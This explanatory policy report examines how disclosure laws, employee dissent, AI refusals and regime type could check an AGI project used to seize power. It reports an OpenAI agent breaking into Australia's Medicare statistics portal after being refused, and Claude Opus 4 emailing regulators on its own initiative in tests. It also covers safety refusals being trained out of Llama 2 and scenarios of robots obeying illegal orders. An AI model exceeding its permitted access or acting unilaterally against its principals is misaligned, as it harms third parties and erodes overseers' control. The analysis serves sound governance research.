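California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They can remove trade secrets and security details but have to explain why. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last requirement is the most useful for detecting a plot, because the chief executive in Forethought's scenario would plot with an unreleased model.

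California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk of a chief executive quietly buying influence with the help of his company's AI wouldn't fit the definition.

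Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the emergency services office, and 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The office keeps the reports confidential, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on last quarter's revenue of $16.96 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

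New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, and the AI Office must keep business secrets confidential.

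These laws would do little about an American government project. States can't regulate federal agencies, so the AI developer laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) wouldn't apply to it. California also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's rules exempt AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

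### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was using an unreleased agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes how the agent requested figures from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some requests, the agent broke in and opened non-public files. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

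OpenAI found the breach while searching old logs, which it had started doing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from government emails. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, 98 days after the breach and 43 days after OpenAI had recorded it.

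OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

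The American and European laws would have contributed almost nothing.

| Law | What it would have revealed about OpenAI's agent | The same agent in a US government agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FOIA | Nothing, because OpenAI isn't an agency | Unclassified records, to anyone who asked; a decision on a request received on 12 August was due by 10 September |
| Securities law | Nothing, because OpenAI is private; if listed, perhaps a line in a quarterly report due by 9 November | Nothing |
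| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly nothing, because nobody was hurt; a qualifying incident would have reached the state, in confidence, by 27 August | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, because it wasn't in force; from 2027 officials will hear of qualifying incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
| EU rules | Probably nothing, because the model was unreleased and the damage slight | Nothing, unless the agency put the model on the European market |

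On paper, FOIA does well here, because the deadline for answering a request filed on the day officials recorded the breach was the day OpenAI sent its email. But the requester would have had to guess that an agent had broken into a foreign statistics portal. If the agent had belonged to the National Security Agency, the reply would probably have been a refusal to confirm or deny. The Australian government couldn't have made the request, because FOIA bars American intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile.

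An American agency would more likely have told its Australian counterpart privately, if it told anyone. The two governments might then have agreed to say nothing. In the real case, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote on 18 September that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A ministerial briefing that day described the incident as classified and warned about media interest. Neither document shows that ministers planned to keep the incident from the public, and Albanese announced it six days later. But officials already knew that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents, so they couldn't count on its silence. They could have counted much more on an ally's intelligence agency, which would have had its own reasons to keep quiet.

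Parliament would have learned less too. OpenAI sent an executive from the United States because it wants customers and goodwill in Australia, whereas the head of a foreign spy agency could ignore the invitation. In November the government also tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, including its correspondence with the company, after a senator requested them. Australian freedom of information law protects documents that a foreign government has sent in confidence, and ministers would probably have objected to tabling such documents on the same grounds.

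OpenAI still waited 29 days after recording the breach to tell Australia, and no disclosure law in the table would have stopped it from waiting indefinitely. Congressional committees might have heard about an American agency's breach in secret, but they weren't entitled to hear even that much from OpenAI. Public embarrassment seems to have changed the company's conduct. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. The Australian government is considering such a rule, which it could enforce much more easily against a company doing business in Australia than against the United States.

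The breach was also an accident, and OpenAI wanted to know what had gone wrong. A holder who had ordered a break-in wouldn't spend $500,000 a day searching its own logs, as OpenAI now does, or email the victim afterwards. All of these laws rely on the holder to describe its own conduct, and even under FOIA the agency searches its own files. An AGI could clear the FOIA backlog in days, but an AGI that obeyed the holder would also decide which records matched a request. Outsiders who suspected deliberate abuse would need somebody inside the project to tell them about it.

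## Can employees check a project by quitting or refusing?

Someone inside a project who suspects deliberate abuse can tell outsiders, refuse to take part, or leave. Leaders will care more if the person is hard to replace, and more still if a whole team leaves at once. But the employee has to know what the project is doing, which a secretive holder will try to prevent, and has to be able to bear the consequences of objecting.

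Quitting can hurt a project by taking away labour, and it may also signal to the public that something is wrong. A junior engineer who happened to see the access logs might be easy to replace but still able to ruin a plot.

### What it costs to object

| | AI company | Federal civil service | Armed forces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving | Possible at any time, but costs unvested shares and sometimes a visa | Possible at any time, but usually ends access to classified work | Usually impossible before the term of service ends |
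| Striking | Legal for most staff below manager | A crime | A crime |
| Refusing an order | The company can dismiss the employee | The agency can dismiss the employee, though most can appeal | Court martial, if the order was lawful |
| Telling a journalist | Dismissal, perhaps a lawsuit | Prison, if the information is classified | Prison, if the information is classified |

The people a company most wants to keep can leave most easily. California, home to most of the American labs, doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so a senior researcher who objected to one lab's plans could start at another within weeks. If a state project had absorbed all the labs, its researchers would have no comparable employer in the country.

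Labs pay staff partly in shares that typically vest (become the employee's own) over four years, so anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. Vested shares can also be at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Anthropic's listing will make it easier for employees who own shares to sell them and leave, while newer employees can look up every day how much they would lose by leaving.

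Quitting or refusing is also riskier for foreign researchers, because someone on an H-1B work visa generally has no more than 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor or leave the United States. This matters less in classified government projects, which seldom employ foreigners. But staff on these projects need security clearances, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board that hears civil servants' appeals can't review an agency's reasons for denying one.

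Federal employees can't legally strike, and scarce skills didn't protect the air traffic controllers who did. About 13,000 of them walked out in August 1981. Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and fired more than 11,000 who didn't. Supervisors, military controllers and the controllers who had stayed kept planes flying on a reduced schedule.

Criminal law makes the biggest difference between the two employers. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison for each unauthorised disclosure of national defence information, and judges haven't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, got more than five years for sending a news site a single report about Russian hacking. Employees of an AI lab face the same law if they work on its classified contracts. Otherwise a leak is more likely to get them fired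 and perhaps sued over trade secrets.

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. A soldier who refuses an order therefore risks conviction if a court later disagrees with him, and wilfully disobeying an officer can bring five years in prison.

### Civil-service protection in 2026

Most career officials can appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but some senior officials lost that protection this year. In February, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career jobs that influence policy. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) estimates that it could cover about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce, and lists "subversion of presidential directives"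 among the grounds for removing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the president decides which jobs to move into the category.

On 3 June Trump made some 8,000 high-ranking civil servants at-will employees, according to *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (Hsu, 2026). *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies had one week to carry this out. The employees can't contest the change, or appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if their agency fires them, although *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (Federal News Network, 2026) notes that they can still sue over retaliation or discrimination. OPM (2026) says the ban on punishing whistleblowers still applies to them, but their own agencies will enforce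 it instead of the Office of Special Counsel, which exists to protect whistleblowers, so an official who reports the head of his agency must ask that same agency for protection.

The senior staff of a government AGI project would fit this category well, since they would advise on what the system does and who may use it. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, defended the rule by saying that federal employees "can't be conscientious objectors in the workforce" if their objections interfere with their work (quoted in Chaedrol, 2026). He has a point, because an elected president can't govern if officials block every policy they dislike. But the rule makes it easier to remove an official for refusing to give the president's campaign staff access to the AGI, as well as for obstructing a tariff.

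Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the rule in court. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reports that Judge Jesse Furman ruled in October that the administration broke civil-service law when it used a cruder method, firing officials by citing the president's powers under Article II. His ruling doesn't settle whether Schedule Policy/Career is legal, since OPM says it rests on an exception in the statute itself.

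### Whom the law protects

On paper, whistleblower law protects government employees more than private ones. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private employees are usually protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and the dangers that worry AI researchers often involve nothing illegal.

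That advantage shrinks in a secret project. The 1989 act doesn't cover the CIA, the National Security Agency or the FBI, whose employees have weaker protections of their own and normally have to go through an inspector general to reach Congress. It also doesn't protect anyone who gives classified information to the press. Capitol Releases (2026) describes a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley to undo court decisions that set a more difficult standard of proof for retaliation claims by employees whose ordinary job is to find problems, such as auditors. In an AGI project, these employees would include the people who test the models.

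Company employees have only patchy whistleblower protection. Anthropic's staff gained some when the company went public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at public companies who report securities fraud. California's SB 53 specifically protects AI employees, but only those whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents, and only for the catastrophic risks that the law requires developers to assess. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on another team who discovered a hidden loyalty would probably have to rely on other laws.

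Retaliation is hard to prove even under a good statute. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can coworkers deciding whether to speak up.

Grassley's main proposal for the industry is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which he introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Under the bill:

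- It covers current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.
- They can report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager who could fix the problem, but the bill doesn't mention journalists.
- A whistleblower who wins gets the job back, with double back pay and damages.
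- If the Labor Department hasn't decided within 180 days, the whistleblower can go to a federal court and ask for a jury.
- No contract can waive these rights or force the whistleblower into arbitration first.

The bill's standard of danger matches the one for civil servants, which would close the biggest gap between the two employers. But nearly every outsider on the list works for the government. An employee who found that the chief executive was trading private access for the president's favour would gain nothing by telling the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss, so only a report to Congress would be useful. The bill defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce and doesn't mention federal agencies, so it probably wouldn't help staff at a state project.

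The bill hasn't become law. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the Senate, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), which should help because three of the six original sponsors are Democrats. Even Anthropic's own draft safety bill would protect whistleblowers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). But that draft would also override some state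 AI laws, so opposition to the rest of the bill could sink whistleblower protections that few people oppose.

### Two dissenters at the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and they let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. He told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. Historians usually call him the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. The army tested the bomb less than seven months after he left.

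Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, stayed and objected. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Robert Oppenheimer wouldn't let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it.

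Rotblat had skills the project valued, but he left alone and in silence. Szilard's group acted together, but by July the Chicago scientists had done most of what the army needed from them, and reactors in Washington state were already making the plutonium. The group also couldn't publish its petition, so the president's office could ignore it without consequence.

### Protests that moved the work

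Google's employees had more success in 2018, at least in changing what Google did. The company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven automatically identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Some 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

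The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir, and by 2025 the government had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven Smart System contract to about $1.3 billion. Google gradually returned to military work. It fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. In May 2026, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and five other companies signed new AI agreements with the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The protest therefore changed one company's policy for less than seven years and didn't stop Maven.

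In February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter to try to stop the work from moving to another company again. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Letting staff at each company know where the others stood was a sensible answer to the problem that had defeated the Maven protesters. But a letter doesn't bind an employer, and OpenAI signed its own agreement that same week. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware, resigned in March over how little deliberation there had been about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the agreement stayed in place.

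The US Justice Department has also passed refused work to someone else. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, resigned because she wouldn't drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. At least six other prosecutors quit. Their superiors kept asking until a lawyer in Washington agreed to sign the request to dismiss the case. The judge dismissed the case but barred the government from reviving it, so officials couldn't hold the charges over the mayor. Sassoon had described in writing the political bargain she suspected, which Adams's lawyers denied, and her resignation did more good by giving the judge evidence than by depriving the department of her labour.

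### Protests that stopped something

In March 2004, US officials interrupted part of a secret surveillance programme by threatening to quit. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of email records was illegal, and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve the programme's renewal. President Bush renewed it without him, but backed down when Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. The agency stopped collecting the records, but started again four months later, when the surveillance court approved the collection under a different law.

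Bush could have replaced all the officials who threatened to resign. But a string of resignations at the top of the Justice Department, eight months before an election, would probably have led reporters to a programme he was keeping secret. The officials had leverage because the public might learn about the programme, so a leader who no longer feared voters or the press would have had little reason to give way.

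Staff at the AI companies have won most clearly on matters that affected themselves. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by defeating the board that was trying to check him. Employees can therefore use their leverage to protect a leader as well as to restrain him.

### A petition with the bosses' signatures

The largest staff statement so far is "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). There were 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories on launch day, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total had passed 1,200 a day later.

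The open letter from frontier lab employees had support from lab leaders. Dario Amodei signed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, by Altman's account, OpenAI helped shape the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's endorsement as a company. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, so they asked the government to act and didn't threaten to stop working. Nearly a quarter of them still withheld their names, which suggests that few employees would publicly sign a letter opposing their chief executive.

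In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said he left partly because the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) says that his warning added to public alarm while senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions. Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules. Coxon may have helped change the politics, but there is no sign that his departure slowed Anthropic's research.

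### What happens when AI does the research

Employees can check a project by quitting or refusing only if the holder needs their work, and the AI companies say they need less and less of it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though under human supervision. OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security noted that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

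The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and such numbers appeal to investors. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The 80% is also easy to misread, because people still decide what code to write and whether to accept it.

Whether a walkout can stop a project depends on how few people could keep it going. If AI can do a fraction *a* of the work and the remaining staff can do each other's jobs, the holder needs only 1 − *a* of the original workforce. If Anthropic's 26% accurately measured replaceable work, about three-quarters of its researchers would have to stay. At 90%, a tenth would be enough, which is roughly the share of OpenAI's employees who didn't sign the 2023 letter. People aren't interchangeable, so the true threshold would be higher. For a while, the few who understood how to supervise the systems might each have more power than researchers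 do now. But a chief executive or president can choose a few dozen people for their loyalty and pay them whatever they ask.

Resigning could even help the holder. In one scenario in Forethought's report on coups, a president orders every department to use AI that puts his instructions first. Officials resign in protest, and he keeps replacing people with loyal AI. If the objectors had stayed, he would at least have had to dismiss them.

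Company employees will probably be the first to lose the power to check a project by quitting or refusing. Much of their work is research and programming that AI could take over, and the companies have the best models before anyone else. Government still needs people to staff buildings and operate vehicles, so until robots improve, a soldier's refusal will be a stronger check than a researcher's, though the soldier faces worse punishment for refusing.

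### Could AI systems refuse instead?

If AI replaces the people who might have refused, developers could train it to refuse in their place. Dwarkesh Patel argues for this with two examples. In 1989, East German border guards didn't shoot the people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning station, judged that a report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He broke protocol by not reporting it as an attack, and may have prevented a nuclear war.

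The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed, and to refuse to help them even if Anthropic is asking. Software has some advantages over employees in refusing, since it has no mortgage to pay or visa to lose. Thousands of copies would also refuse together, whereas soldiers in a coup each have to guess what the others will do.

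Whoever holds a model's weights can train its refusals out. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist when the company corrects or retrains it. That is sensible while nobody can be sure that a model's values are good, but it means that Claude's refusal lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

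A model is also easier to deceive than a guard at a wall. The guards could see that the people in front of them were unarmed, but a system in a data centre has only the information its operators give it, and they could tell it that a real arrest list was part of an exercise. If the designers misjudge what the model should refuse, every copy will make the same mistake, perhaps in the middle of a war.

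A model's refusal also doesn't warn anyone, so a plotter can try another model without anyone outside knowing. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators about apparent fraud when its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. Anthropic treated this as a problem because a model that misreads the evidence could ruin innocent people. It might be safer to send a record of certain refusals to a court or a congressional committee, but the holder would have to leave that connection in place, as with Amodei's off switch.

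Each developer currently decides what its models refuse. Patel warns that one person's virtue is another person's misalignment, and he thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to set these rules. Letting companies set them is also dangerous, because a few employees would decide which orders an army may carry out. Forethought suggests that developers write into their published rules that models must follow the law and refuse to insert secret loyalties, and that several independent groups test whether the models comply. A government could require its suppliers to do both.

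A model that refused only plainly illegal orders wouldn't conflict with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". Doubtful orders would be harder, such as sending troops into a city on a disputed reading of an emergency law. A soldier decides such a case on the spot and answers to a court afterwards. With AI, somebody would have to decide in advance for the whole army. In a Forethought scenario, officials train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first, and the robots obey some of his illegal orders.

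## Does the answer depend on the type of government?

The danger of giving a head of state an army of obedient machines depends on who he is and who could remove him. Political scientists often sort countries into four types. The ruler of a closed autocracy faces no multiparty election. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they aren't free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the government. Many countries, including the United States, are moving from one type to another.

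### Countries that are losing their checks

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg combines ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts into a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and only 31 of the democracies are liberal. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 (54%) are now autocracies.

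The 54% excludes nine democracies that declined and are now recovering. Five of them, including Brazil and Poland, began recovering before democracy broke down, and the other four did so afterwards. Including these nine gives 19 breakdowns in 37 declines, or about half. That share could rise, because eight of the 13 countries on the list that are still democracies were added only this year or last.

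The United States scored 0.79 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. Viktor Orbán took more than four years to lower Hungary's score by as much, and Narendra Modi took about a decade in India. For the first time in over 50 years, the United States does not count as a liberal democracy in Nord and colleagues' data, though their margin of error makes this classification uncertain. The country's score for elections has held up, partly because V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when a country has one. In November 2026 Democrats won control of the Senate, so American voters can still take a chamber of Congress away from the president's party.

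Experts who dislike a leader may mark his country down in their ratings. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked instead at things anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. Their data end before Trump's second term, though. In 2025, Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters.

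Congress would be the main check on a government AGI project, while a private lab relies mainly on the courts to protect it from the president. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the US president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over 100 years. Its score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. If those scores are roughly right, the main check on a government project has weakened much faster than the main protection for a private lab. The new Senate may reverse some of that.

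Even a well-established democracy can elect a leader who tries to seize power. In December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's president, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not obeyed. The legislature impeached Yoon that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. If the troops had been robots, the outcome would have depended on whether their designers had foreseen such an order.

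Military coups are rare in mature democracies, but Davidson told AXRP that these countries have lately looked much less robust against leaders who remove the checks on themselves one at a time. AGI makes this worse because the leading developers are in the United States, whose democracy score is falling fast, and in China, a closed autocracy. None of the 31 liberal democracies has a leading developer, although some have smaller ones, such as France's Mistral.

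### Who removes a dictator

Voters can't remove a dictator, but other people often do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik collected every case from 1946 to 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost power by unconstitutional means. He could establish what happened in 303 of them.

| How the ruler fell | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
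| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "insiders" to mean members of the ruler's inner circle, his government or his security forces, such as Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The figures leave out rulers who died in office or left under the regime's own rules, so they don't show how often insiders get rid of a bad ruler. Insiders also tend to replace a ruler with one of themselves, so the threat of a coup restrains the ruler more than it helps the people he governs.

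According to Svolik, hardly any dictator controls enough resources to govern alone, so he shares power with generals, party officials or rich families. No court can enforce the bargain between them, and his allies can hold him to it only by threatening to replace him. They can never be sure that a rebellion would succeed, which lets him take a little more power than they agreed to. If he gets away with this several times, he may become what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer threaten. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, so none of them lost power to his inner circle. Svolik thinks few dictators become this secure.

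AGI could let many more rulers reach that point, because it would do the work they need allies for. A ruler can't read a million people's messages himself, so he depends on a security chief, who could turn against him. If AI reads the messages, the ruler can dismiss the security chief and also monitor everyone else who might plot against him. Davidson adds that leaders who are centralising power currently need an ideology that supporters can rally behind, which rules out the most brazen moves. They wouldn't need to persuade an AI that followed instructions.

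Popular uprisings also depend partly on insiders. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to break them up. The army soon refused to keep using force, and within three days the new authorities had arrested him.

Insiders would lose their check on the ruler only gradually, since generals will command armed soldiers until robots replace those soldiers. The few engineers who can change the model would also be better placed to betray the ruler than any security chief was, though the ruler could watch them much more closely than he can watch an officer corps. He might also doubt the AI's loyalty and keep some human rivals in place to balance it.

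In principle, a private company that built the AI could be one of the allies a ruler needs. Whether it could refuse him depends on how independent it is.

### How independent are Chinese AI companies?

Most of China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are private companies, but the Communist Party has people inside many private companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires companies to support these organisations. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee has no formal power to overrule the chief executive. Its official job is to see that the company follows the law and Party policy, but it also means that some employees answer to the Party as well as to their boss.

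The state has also bought "special management shares", tiny stakes that come with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. In 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. Both subsidiaries run media businesses, where the government mostly wants a say over content, so these stakes are weak evidence about who directs the companies' AI research. The ByteDance deal does show that the state can get a board seat with a 1% stake.

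China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Chinese officials point out that the same law requires the agencies to respect people's rights. American companies also receive secret orders. Yahoo challenged one before the surveillance court in 2008 and lost, but the judges who heard its case couldn't be dismissed by the president. A Chinese company that objected would have to appeal to courts led by the Party.

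Companies also know what has happened to founders who displeased the government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant, from going public in what would have been the largest stock-market listing ever, and Ma dropped out of public view for months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant. He was back in favour by February 2025, when he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders.

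The most recent case involves Manus, an AI agent company that had tried to leave China. It started in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that in March China's state planning agency summoned two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing from Singapore, where they were living. The agency questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country.

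In April the agency prohibited the sale. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus announced in August that it was separating from Meta and had to delete some users' data to satisfy regulators. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that the same founders still lead the company and quotes officials who say the review followed the law. Other governments, including the American one, also block foreign takeovers, but an American founder whose deal Washington blocked could normally still fly home. Manus had a foreign office and, for a few months, a foreign owner, but Beijing still had power over it.

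Since early 2026 the government has also restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. An engineer who objects to a project can therefore no longer emigrate simply by finding another job. Bloomberg suggests some ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important.

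Beijing is also tightening its control over the export of Chinese AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models that run on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model over the internet. Days later, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

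The line Beijing has drawn affects who holds the technology. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that no government can recall. If it instead sells access over the internet, the weights stay on its servers, and a government with authority over the company can order it to change the model or cut off users.

Even so, China's AI companies are not departments of state. They compete fiercely, choose their own products, and sometimes do things officials dislike. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) repeats a Gizmodo report that the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. The government would hardly need to investigate companies it already ran. The government also needs their engineers, which gives the companies some bargaining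 power in ordinary business. But no Chinese AI company has fought the state in public as Anthropic fought the Pentagon, and the Manus case suggests that any that tried would lose quickly.

### A simple model

A would-be autocrat is dangerous with a state AGI project, but he is also dangerous if he can take over a private one. A simple model shows how the two compare. The model is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. It uses four probabilities:

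- *b* is the chance that a would-be autocrat holds the government.
- *a* is the chance that such a ruler succeeds in seizing power if he has AGI.
- *s* is the chance that he can commandeer a private company's AGI.
- *f* is the chance that the company's own leaders use its AGI to seize power.

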